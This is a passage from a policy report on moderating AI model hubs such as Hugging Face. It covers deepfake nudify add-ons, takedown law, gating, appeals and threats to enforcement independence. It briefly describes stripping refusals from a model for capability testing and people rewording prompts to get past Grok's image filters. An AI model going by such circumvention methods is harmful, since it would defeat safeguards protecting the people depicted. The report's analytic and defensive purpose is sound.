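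Users can also add abilities to a model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that in about 15 minutes, someone could train an add-on to depict a particular person, using as few as 20 pictures of them and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Testing the original image model would not show what an add-on trained later could do.

A pass applies only to the exact file that the hub tested. The hub can record the file's hash beside the result so that users can check they have the same version. It can also withdraw the pass when the developer uploads a new version. It should not extend a model's pass to its derivatives.

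For dangerous skills, such as writing attacks on browsers, a hub could make the test more realistic by removing the refusals from its own copy of the model. If the altered copy still could not write a working attack, a user who only removed the refusals would probably do no better. Further training could teach the model the skill, although this usually takes more data and expertise. Such tests are expensive, so a hub might reserve them for the few most capable new models and use its records of model families to find their derivatives.

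Test results stay valid longer for a Space whose model runs on the hub's machines. Visitors cannot retrain that model, and the hub can repeat its test whenever the owner changes the code or the weights. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly distinguishes safeguards inside a model, which fine-tuning can remove, from controls outside it, which can remain. If an owner replaced the model in a Space with an uncensored one, a filter run by the hub would still check every request, whereas the owner could delete a filter that was part of the Space's code.

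## Handling reports, removals and appeals

A hub that tests only some of its models will learn about many of the others from people who report them. For example, a teacher might find an add-on on Hugging Face that generates images of her, with sample pictures that show her naked. She wants it removed quickly, but the uploader may insist that it depicts somebody else.

### Making a report

On Hugging Face, the teacher would open a menu on the add-on's page, choose "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" or "other", and describe the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. That works for reporting a broken file, but it would show the uploader and anyone else viewing the page who she is and how strongly she objects. Reports about rude comments go to the moderation team instead. She could also write to a safety address that Brigitte Tousignant,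 a company spokeswoman, gave to the AI publication Transformer in July 2025.

Copyright owners get clearer directions. Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas records it, gives them a dedicated address for notices and 14 business days to take legal action if the uploader files a valid objection. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked the company to describe the equivalent process for people depicted in fake intimate images made with a hosted tool.

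A useful report identifies the exact page and file, explains which law or rule the item breaks, and includes evidence that staff can check. A reported photograph is usually enough evidence by itself, but for a model the evidence may be its name, its sample images, or a prompt and settings that let staff reproduce the result. The teacher should not have to make new nude pictures of herself to prove that the add-on works.

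### When a notice creates liability

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, protects a host from liability for illegal material that its users store, as long as the host does not know about the material. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove or block the material or it loses the protection. Anyone may send the host a notice, which counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal.

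The teacher's sample pictures and her statement that she never agreed to them would probably meet this standard, but a message that some image model "could make deepfakes" probably would not. Even a host that loses its protection is liable only if it has broken some other law.

Showing that a model is illegal is harder than showing that a picture is, and a breach of the hub's own policy is not enough to show this. The EU made it easier on 2 December 2026, when it began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that systems with adequate safeguards are exempt, and that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model is liable for the altered version. A notice about a nudify Space should therefore show that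 the Space has no filter or that its filter fails.

The DSA does not let governments impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity, so a regulator could not use it to make Hugging Face test every model. A hub does not lose its liability protection merely by searching voluntarily. In Australia, by contrast, rules from the online safety regulator, eSafety, require Hugging Face to enforce its own terms on child abuse and pro-terror material whenever it learns of a breach, whether from a user or from its own checks.

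A removal system that relies on notices leaves most of the searching to victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them (46 women) to deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were still online. A politician may have staff who can look for such images, but a teacher might not learn about images of her until a pupil mentions them.

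### Sorting urgent cases

Ranking reports by how grave the harm is, how fast it is growing and how easily staff could undo a mistake makes more sense than answering them in order of arrival, which may leave a child abuse image waiting behind a dozen licence disputes. A live Space that undresses people in photos should rank near the top on all three counts. Staff can pause it within minutes, much as PyPI quarantines a suspicious package, and restart it if the report was wrong. A new weights file is also urgent, because the hub cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

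The DSA requires platforms to give priority to trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert at spotting illegal content. One of them, the French association Point de Contact, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and platforms removed 97 percent of the items, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*. The removal rate was 99.88 percent for child protection cases, but INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) reports a rate of only 64 percent for non-consensual intimate images.

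Part of this gap probably exists because a moderator can usually recognise a child abuse image by looking at it, but cannot see whether an adult consented. A platform could close much of the gap by accepting the depicted person's signed statement unless the uploader has proof of consent.

### Choosing a remedy

Under Hugging Face's policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and the company can remove content or suspend accounts. It has said that in less clear cases it looks at where an item came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The table lists the main remedies from mildest to most severe.

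| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | The model is lawful, but users may not know about a risk, such as racist output | It deters nobody who wants that output |
| Gating | A known group, such as researchers, has good reason to use a risky model | One approved user can pass the file on |
| Delisting | Casual visitors are the main worry, or staff are still investigating | Anyone with the link can still download the file |
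| Disabling a Space | The harm comes from running the model in the browser | The weights may remain available beside it |
| Takedown | The item is illegal or has little use except a forbidden one | Earlier downloads survive |
| Account ban | The uploader keeps breaking the rules, or has done so gravely and on purpose | The person can open another account |

Staff should take down the teacher's add-on, record the file's hash to block exact copies, and look through the uploader's other files. A warning might be enough for someone who misunderstood a rule about satire, but hardly for someone with thirty add-ons of local women. Under the DSA, platforms above a certain size must warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. If staff suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, the hub must also inform the police.

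### Evidence on gating

On Hugging Face, the uploader normally sets up a model's gate and chooses whether to approve applicants individually or automatically. The gate helps a careful developer keep some people out, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants criminals to use the model from letting them in. The uploader of the uncensored GLM-5.3, for example, had put it behind a gate.

Nobody appears to have measured whether gating reduces misuse. A drop in downloads would not prove that it does, since an access form also deters people with harmless plans. The best-known failure of gating involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and Meta could not get the copies back.

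Some biosecurity researchers favour managed access, in which staff vet each applicant, for biological models that might help someone design a dangerous virus. There seem to be no studies of whether it prevents misuse of these models either. One case suggests that substitutes can appear quickly. In November 2024 Google DeepMind began letting academics apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. That month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anybody could download. AlphaFold 3's terms mainly excluded commercial users, so the case is weak evidence about whether managed access deters attackers.

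Gating could still be useful if hubs verified identities. An applicant who has given a real name has more to lose, and the hub can contact everyone who downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous. Gating works better for a Space than for weights, because the hub can withdraw a visitor's access at any time.

### Reasons and appeals

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that removes or restricts an item must tell the uploader what it did, which facts it relied on, and which law or term the item broke. It must also disclose any use of automated tools in reaching the decision and explain how to challenge the decision. The host may reveal who complained only where strictly necessary.

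These explanations matter most where rules are vague. When Hugging Face removed one uncensored hacking model and left similar ones up, an observer could not tell which rule it had applied. The DSA would not have changed this, because it requires platforms to explain a removal to the uploader rather than to the public.

Mid-sized and large platforms must also accept free appeals for at least six months after a decision, and may not let software alone decide them. Husovec's *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* puts the lower limit at 50 employees or €10 million in annual turnover. Hugging Face is well above it, with revenue running at $100 million a year. The teacher can appeal too if the hub rejects her report.

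Hugging Face takes appeals by email. According to ConductAtlas, the company promises in its policy to review them diligently but sets no deadline. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says it puts appeals in a separate queue, where other moderators, the product team or lawyers review them, depending on the type of violation. A second reviewer is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake out of pride, but may still share the same assumptions if both work under the same manager.

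If the internal appeal fails, either side can turn to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that this includes people whose notices a platform rejected. Platforms must engage with the body, but its decisions do not bind them, as Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025) points out. A user can still go to court. Hugging Face's policy offers outside settlement only to users in the EU.

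The law these bodies should apply is also unsettled. Gradoni and Ortolani, in *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement*, consider the platform's terms, contract law and human rights, and suggest that human rights may strike the best balance. The choice could decide a dispute about an uncensored chat model. Hugging Face's terms let it moderate unlisted material case by case, so a body that applied only those terms would probably side with the company. A body that applied human rights would also have to weigh the developer's freedom of expression.

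### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Shultz and colleagues note that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and British rules now require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate imagery within 48 hours. The American rule comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, whose removal duties have applied since May 2026. Only the person depicted, or someone acting for them, can request removal. They must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that the person depicted did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

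The Act covers services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. A model hub probably qualifies, since users supply nearly everything on it, although Congress evidently had social media in mind. A larger problem is that the duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction", and a model is not one in any ordinary sense.

In the teacher's case, the hub would have to remove the nude sample pictures within 48 hours, but it could probably leave up the file that made them. Her lawyer might reply that the federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That wording fits a compressed photograph much better than an add-on, which needs a separate image model and a prompt to produce a new picture. A Space that shows its results only to the visitor who asked for them is an equally poor fit. No court appears to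 have decided the question.

The Act also protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, and it gives the uploader no right to object. A hub with two days to decide therefore has good reason to remove material before investigating the complaint. This does little damage when the material is sample pictures, because the uploader can replace them. If the same rule applied to models, a false complaint could take down software that other people's projects depend on.

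### Transformer's reports to Hugging Face

Transformer's journalists found dozens of models on Hugging Face in July 2025 that were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, after users had re-uploaded thousands of models that Civitai had banned. One depicted a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been on the site for almost five months. Shortly before publication, the journalists sent Hugging Face a link to every model they had reviewed.

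By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models. One of the remaining models made videos of the same actress, and its description mentioned a dress from a film released when she was 15. The company had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and a brief search found many more such models from the same accounts. Tousignant said the team was "always working on identifying content" that broke its guidelines, but did not answer when Transformer asked whether the team looked for such models itself or relied on reports.

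In June 2026, Transformer followed up with *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, which describes one user with more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The file names showed that the add-ons were for BigLust, an image model used mainly for pornography. None had an age check. Hugging Face had received the links but had not commented by publication.

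In between, the company had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress. The uploaders from 2025 had lost some or all of their files, but most still seemed to have their accounts.

Transformer did not publish how many links it sent or how many led to removals, so its findings give no removal rate. They are still informative because these were easy cases. The file names revealed their purpose, Hugging Face's policy already banned the material, and reporters had supplied exact addresses. The company had less legal reason to act quickly. A journalist's list does not trigger the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline, and in June 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had an express ban in force on distributing such tools, though Britain had passed one.

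### European scrutiny of Hugging Face

Sarah El Haïry, the French High Commissioner for Children, referred the AI Forensics audit to the European Commission. Loupia reports that she also referred it to the French regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for reports of illegal content. On 30 July 2026 the Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

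The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal step against Hugging Face since then. When the nudification ban took effect in December, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they kept nudify apps off their services. Its announcement of the requests did not mention Hugging Face.

The DSA's division of powers may explain the omission. The Commission directly supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below that threshold, although the DSA also counts visitors without accounts. A smaller platform answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is established. Hugging Face has a French company in Paris, so its main regulator is probably Arcom. The Commission's examination could therefore end with a referral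 to Arcom, or with action under the AI Act, which national authorities enforce alongside the Commission's AI Office.

### What an assessor should ask for

Hugging Face does not appear to publish how many reports it receives, how many items it removes or how often it reverses a decision. The DSA requires mid-sized platforms to publish annual moderation figures, including the median time to act on notices and the number of decisions reversed on appeal. Mozilla released its report for 2025 in February 2026 (*2025 Transparency Reports*, 2026).

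| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | The median and the slowest tenth, for each kind of harm | It leaves out the time before anyone reported the item |
| Share of reports upheld | Separate figures for victims, trusted flaggers and other users | Careless reports lower it even if staff decide well |
| Share of appeals won | Separate figures for uploaders and for people whose reports failed | Most people never appeal |
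| Repeat uploads | Removed items that return, and new violations by users who have already had items removed | Hashes miss altered copies |

The share of appeals won is especially easy to misread. If a hub removes 2,000 models, hears 40 appeals and reverses 20 decisions, uploaders win half of their appeals, but the hub has admitted mistakes in only 1 percent of removals. Neither number is the error rate. To estimate it, an independent reviewer could examine a random sample of the 1,960 removals that nobody appealed. If 10 percent of the sample were wrong, the hub would have made about 216 mistakes in total, including the 20 it reversed. A random sample of rejected reports would show how often staff leave harmful models up.

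Hugging Face (2023) made a similar point in comments on the EU's draft template for these reports. It wanted platforms to publish how often they miss violations and how often they wrongly flag harmless items, along with overall accuracy, and to break these figures down by language and demographic group. Accuracy alone can be nearly meaningless. If one model in 1,000 breaks a rule, a scanner that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate.

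## Keeping enforcement independent

A platform can make few mistakes overall and still be lenient with the developers it most needs to keep. Such a platform is captured, meaning that some of its decisions serve an owner, a large customer, a payment firm or an official instead of following the published rule.

Outsiders can seldom prove why a platform made an enforcement decision. They can compare how it treated similar products, or look at what changed after someone pressured it. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a powerful party sometimes asks for what the rule already required.

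### How Apple handled Grok

In early 2026 people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make many sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. They shared many of the images on X, Musk's social network. Both products had apps in Apple's store, and in January three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove them. Apple defends its control over iPhone apps by arguing that its review keeps users safe. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*, the senators warned that tolerating Grok would weaken this argument both in court and with the public.

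Apple made no public comment, but it gave its account in a letter to the senators on 30 January. NBC News later obtained the letter, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarises it. Apple said it had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content. It rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After a second attempt, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version after further exchanges.

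xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. Far fewer sexualised images then appeared on X, but NBC found that people could still get similar ones from Grok by rewording their prompts.

That same month, Apple removed more than half of the nudify apps that the Tech Transparency Project had found in its store. Grok had done the same kind of harm on a much larger scale, yet it stayed in the store while xAI tried several times to fix it. Apple had more reason to be careful with Musk than with the developer of an obscure face-swap app. In August 2025 his companies had sued Apple, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the store's rankings. Removing Grok would have given them another complaint against Apple, and removing X would have angered many iPhone owners.

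The comparison is less damning than it looks. The other nudify apps also stayed in the store, and Apple routinely lets developers correct rejected submissions. Most people use X to read posts and Grok to answer questions, so removing the apps would have blocked a lot of lawful use, while people who wanted fake nudes could have gone to Grok's website. The threat of removal may also have protected people whom removal would not have, because xAI changed the service itself and not just the iPhone app.

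It is hard to say how much of that change was due to Apple. MacRumors calls Apple the instigator, but Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok that month, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X.

Negotiating with xAI was probably better than removing Grok at once, but the secrecy is harder to defend. Parents and victims could not know that Apple considered Grok in breach of its rules, and a small developer facing removal could not ask for the same number of attempts. As a middle course, Apple could have required xAI to switch off the editing of photographs of people until a tester had tried and failed to undress anyone with it. Users would have kept the rest of the app.

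To show favouritism, an investigator would need to know how often Apple warns small developers before removing their lawful products, and how much notice it gives them. Apple's yearly totals don't include either figure.

### Commissions and Epic v. Apple

Apple also has a financial stake in app review, because it takes a commission from many of the apps it polices. When Epic Games took the company to trial in 2021, the standard rate was 30 percent of digital sales, or 15 percent for smaller developers.

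In August 2020 Epic, the maker of Fortnite, switched on a payment system in the game's iPhone version that bypassed Apple's commission. The code had passed Apple's review in an earlier update, and Epic activated it from its own servers, much as the developers of disguised nudify apps would later do. Apple removed Fortnite within hours, although the game had earned the company more than $100 million in commission, according to an Apple manager's testimony. Epic sued Apple the same day.

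The trial produced an unusual amount of evidence about review. Eric Friedman, who led an anti-fraud team at Apple, had compared the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". An internal email from 2018 listed the video service Hulu among developers with access to a tool for cancelling and refunding subscriptions that ordinary developers could not use. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75 percent, so Apple could have afforded a larger review team. But she accepted that human review made the store safer, and she ruled for Apple on all but one of Epic's claims.

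On that remaining claim, she ordered Apple to let developers link to payment pages outside the store. Apple complied but kept nearly all of its commission by charging 27 percent on purchases made through the links. It also showed users a warning screen before they left the app. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Her ruling quotes an employee who worked on the warning and recommended the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it".

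This is the best evidence from the case that an owner's revenue can distort a safety measure. The employees chose the wording to please executives who wanted customers to stay, and users who saw the screen could not have known that. Some warnings about outside payment pages are still justified, since a few of those pages are fraudulent.

There is much less evidence that Apple tolerates harmful apps for the sake of commission. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified in April 2026 had earned $122 million across both stores over their lifetimes. Even a 30 percent commission on all of it would have given Apple and Google about $37 million between them. Apple's services business, which includes the App Store, took in $109 billion in its 2025 financial year, or about $37 million every three hours. A single critical news story about nudify apps probably costs Apple more than the commission.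 Saving money on reviewers is a likelier motive.

Apple removed Fortnite within hours of it breaking a rule that protects Apple's income, but gave Grok several chances after it broke a rule that protects other people. Part of this difference in speed has an innocent explanation, since Epic broke its contract deliberately and could have undone the change in minutes, whereas an image filter takes time to build and test. Still, responsibility for the store's income overlapped with responsibility for its rules. At the time of the trial, Phil Schiller, the executive in charge of the App Store, also led the internal board that made the final decision on disputed apps.

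### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face takes no commission on downloads, but its independence now depends on a much larger company. In September 2026 NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) splits the price into about $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in equity to retain employees. NVIDIA had been a minor investor since 2023, but in 2025 Hugging Face reportedly refused another $500 million from it because the founders wanted to stay independent and the money would have made NVIDIA the largest minority shareholder (Nusca, *It's official*, 2026).

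After the purchase, Hugging Face's moderators would have to judge their owner's uploads. NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. If the audit of image editors described earlier had found that an NVIDIA model could be used to undress people in images, a moderator who had disabled a rival's Space for the same fault should disable NVIDIA's too. The moderator would then have to explain the decision to a parent company that wanted its model to succeed.

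NVIDIA also has a subtler conflict of interest over open models in general. Large customers such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are designing their own chips to depend less on NVIDIA, and Nusca reports that NVIDIA therefore sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Anyone who downloads a model needs a chip to run it, whether or not the model is uncensored, so NVIDIA would gain slightly from a hub that removed as little as possible.

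The two companies already campaign together against restrictions. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Delangue both signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a July 2026 letter that urged the American government to support open models. Fortune (2026) mentions more than twenty other companies as signatories, while NVIDIA gives a figure of more than 200 companies and organisations, which may include later additions. Hugging Face held these views before the sale, so NVIDIA did not impose them. But an independent hub could have changed its position more easily than one owned by a company that sells the hardware models run on, for example after a serious attack using a model it had hosted.

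The campaign also gives NVIDIA a reason to enforce rules. Officials in Washington are worried about open models, and each scandal on the largest hub would strengthen the case for restricting them. This incentive is strongest for harms that make the news, so it does much less for a teacher whose pupils are using an add-on that nobody outside her school has heard of.

NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will stay neutral. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks executives' promises, divides the pledge into four parts:

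| Promise | Where NVIDIA made it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face remains an open platform for the whole AI industry | Regulatory filing of 3 September |
| Model makers and users can go on uploading and downloading what they choose | Regulatory filing of 3 September |
| The platform continues to support other companies' chips | Regulatory filing of 3 September |
| Nobody has to use NVIDIA's computing to build on the platform or deploy through it | Huang's own account and the company's blog |

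The filing carries more weight than a post because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a filing. But it describes an intention, and developers could not easily sue if NVIDIA changed its plans after the sale. Management can also change. Huang resigned on 11 November, and according to EconoTimes the board reinstated him on 23 November and he resumed the job on 1 December. Delangue said the upheaval had not derailed the purchase. On 5 December, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that NVIDIA had missed the deadline for its quarterly accounts after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls. The company admitted that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone". The weaknesses concern financial reporting and not a model hub, but they give people less reason to rely on a promise that only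 management can enforce.

All four promises concern competition and access, and none commits Hugging Face to apply its safety rules equally to NVIDIA's models. Read literally, the second promise would prevent the hub from removing anything, because someone who uploads a nudify tool has also chosen what to upload. NVIDIA surely did not mean that, and its announcement mentions improving safety on the platform, but a developer whose model Hugging Face removed would be sure to quote the promise.

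Delangue also offers the reassurance that nearly everything Hugging Face makes is open source, so "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", that is, copy the code and develop it separately. SiliconANGLE considers the threat of a fork stronger than any promise, arguing that NVIDIA paid for developers' trust and would lose it by favoring its own chips on the platform. That is plausible. Developers who use a rival's chips would quickly notice if their models stopped working, and they know how to set up an alternative, although they would have to bring millions of models and users with them. But the threat doesn't protect enforcement of safety rules, because the people in fake nude images are mostly not developers on the hub, and the developers most likely to leave over moderation want less of it.

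On 4 December, NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have been asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). By the end of October, the department had not announced a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review.

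In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the pledge to become the central issue in the American and European reviews. Regulators can examine a precedent in NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. NVIDIA promised to keep access open then, too. The Justice Department is also looking into that purchase, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If SchedMD's customers with rival chips have had good service since the purchase, the new promise deserves more credit.

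### Card processors and Civitai

A payment firm can have a lot of power over a model hub, as Civitai, the hub for image models, learned in 2025. Civitai sells subscriptions and credits for generating images, so it needs to accept bank cards. Its card processor answers to a bank and to the card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, whose rules forbid illegal transactions and let them object to transactions that could damage their brands.

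In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on several kinds of extreme sexual content, citing the demands of its payment partners. The changes did not satisfy its processor, which stopped handling card payments in May. Civitai told users that the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated material, even when it was legal. Civitai also banned all models of real people that month.

Until then, Civitai had allowed models of celebrities but forbidden sexual images of them. Journalists and researchers had documented for well over a year that people used the models to make such images anyway. Victims' complaints had failed to change the policy, but pressure from the payment firms changed it within weeks.

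The threat to Civitai's income was not the only cause of the ban. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May, and Civitai also cited new laws when it announced the ban. It is impossible to know whether Civitai would have acted that spring without the financial threat, but that threat was immediate, while the Act's removal duties were still a year away.

Civitai at least changed its published rule and applied the new one to everybody, rather than making a secret exception for a favoured customer. But its rule-making had been captured, because a payment firm had written the rule. Such a firm wants to avoid fines, chargebacks and embarrassment, and a simple ban on all models of real people serves that aim well. Satirists who lost harmless models under the ban could not appeal to the processor, because they had no contract with it.

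Two game shops had a similar experience two months later, in July 2025. Steam removed a number of sexual games, and itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it worked out which ones its payment partners would accept. An Australian campaign group had lobbied the payment companies over games depicting rape and incest. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on lawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule when they objected. A developer asking who had decided against her game would have got a different answer from each company.

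Pressure from payment firms can be quick and effective, and it worked on a hub that had resisted other kinds of pressure. But it is poorly suited to decisions that require judgement. A card network could just as easily object to a lawful model for sex education or an archive of war photographs, and a small hub would have to give in before it could find another processor.

### ICEBlock and the rule against coercion

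Officials can press a platform to remove something without using formal power. ICEBlock was a free iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It alerted users within five miles of a sighting, and reports disappeared after four hours. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, released it in April 2025 with Apple's approval, and it gained more than a million users.

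On 24 September a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas. Officials said he had searched for apps that track the agency's officers. On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding" that it remove ICEBlock, and that Apple had done so. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. It told Aaron that the app broke its guideline on objectionable content because people could use it to harm officers.

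The shooting and the demand had both come after April, but Apple's guideline and ICEBlock's basic purpose had not changed since then. Apple might reasonably have judged the app more dangerous after an attack on an ICE office. But Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report speed checks, which also reveals where officers are. Apple also removed ICEBlock on the day it received the demand, which left little time to examine the evidence.

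Aaron sued Bondi and other officials, but not Apple, in a federal court in Washington in December 2025. The First Amendment restrains the government, while a private store may generally refuse a lawful app for its own reasons. Aaron claims the officials used Apple's store to suppress speech they could not have banned themselves.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) argued that she was punishing it for its views. The Court held that officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to cut ties with that speaker, but may not coerce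 a private company into doing so. The NRA had to show that someone could reasonably understand Vullo's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech.

Lower courts often look at four things to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, their power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Aaron has a good case on the first two, because Bondi used the word "demanding" and her department was already suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. His case is weaker on the other two. Apple said that safety information had persuaded it, and no threat from Bondi's department to the company has become public. But she had threatened Aaron himself, saying on television in July that he "better watch out".

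Aaron must also show that the officials caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed a case about social media posts because the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to pressure from particular officials. Many platforms had begun to restrict such posts before the government asked. Bondi's announcement supplies the connection that those plaintiffs lacked. If she had made the same call without announcing it, Aaron might have received only a standard message about objectionable content.

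Even a complete court victory may not bring ICEBlock back. A court can order officials to stop threatening Apple, but Apple might still keep the app out to avoid further trouble. Damages are uncertain too. The NRA won in the Supreme Court, but in 2025 an appeals court found that Vullo was immune from its claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

By contrast, the senators who wrote to Apple about Grok had no individual power to punish the company. They too asked it to remove an app, but they made an argument that Apple could reject, and they asked it to enforce a rule against images that the law increasingly forbids. Formal removal orders are different again, because the state at least names a law that a court can examine.

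### Safeguards and the cases they would have changed

The usual proposals for protecting moderators' independence would each have made a difference in some of these cases and almost none in others.

| Safeguard | Where it would have helped | Where it would have changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons, for warnings as well as removals | Grok: the public would have known that Apple found a breach, and other developers could have asked for equal treatment | ICEBlock: Bondi and Apple both announced their reasons at once |
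| A log of government requests | ICEBlock: Aaron could have seen what the officials had told Apple | Civitai: the demand came from a private company |
| Appeals to an outside body | ICEBlock: somebody with nothing to fear from the Justice Department would have applied the guideline | Civitai: the new rule plainly covered the models it removed |
| Separation of review from sales | Apple's warning screen, and Hugging Face under NVIDIA | ICEBlock and Civitai: the pressure came from outside the company |

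Stores also need to publish their reasons for leaving a product up. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give reasons to a developer whose app it restricts, but Apple restricted nothing when it warned xAI and then relented. Whenever a store gives a widely used app a formal warning, it could publish a short notice stating the rule and the deadline, and later add the outcome. A notice published while an unsafe feature is still available would show people where to find it, so the store might reasonably wait until the developer has fixed the feature or the deadline has passed.

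A count of officials' requests is of limited use. Apple already reports how many apps it removes at governments' demand in each country, but these totals don't distinguish one removal from another. A useful log would contain each request, the office that sent it, the law it relied on, if any, and what the platform did. It would have to include phone calls and meetings, because officials who want to avoid a record will not put their requests in writing. Secrecy orders and live criminal investigations would justify delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently.

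A log also protects the platform. An employee who answers a call from a minister's office can say that the company will publish the request, and some callers will reconsider.

Outside appeals work only if the appeals body can reach a different decision without suffering for it. European dispute bodies have some of this independence, but platforms may ignore their decisions. A platform could agree in advance to follow these decisions in one narrow class of cases, where it removed an item after an informal request from an official and had earlier approved the same item under the same rule. Few cases would qualify, but Apple's removal of ICEBlock would have. Apple might have welcomed being able to tell the Justice Department that it no longer controlled the decision. The department could still have pressed its antitrust case harder, which no appeals body can prevent.

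The regulation of credit-rating agencies offers a model for separating review from sales. Like app stores, these agencies are paid by the companies they judge, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave high ratings to many securities that later proved nearly worthless. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014 bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine it also takes part in sales or marketing. An app store could similarly keep staff who manage relations with large developers out of review decisions, and send disputed cases to an executive whose pay does not depend on the store's income. The separation would be incomplete, since both departments would still answer to the same chief executive.

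None of this would have helped Civitai much. A hub in its position needs a second payment processor and warning before it is cut off. If payment firms had to name the rule a hub had broken and give it some weeks to respond, the hub could remove the offending material and dispute the rest. Card networks would object that they need to immediately cut off sites selling child abuse material, and an exception for plainly illegal content would meet that concern.

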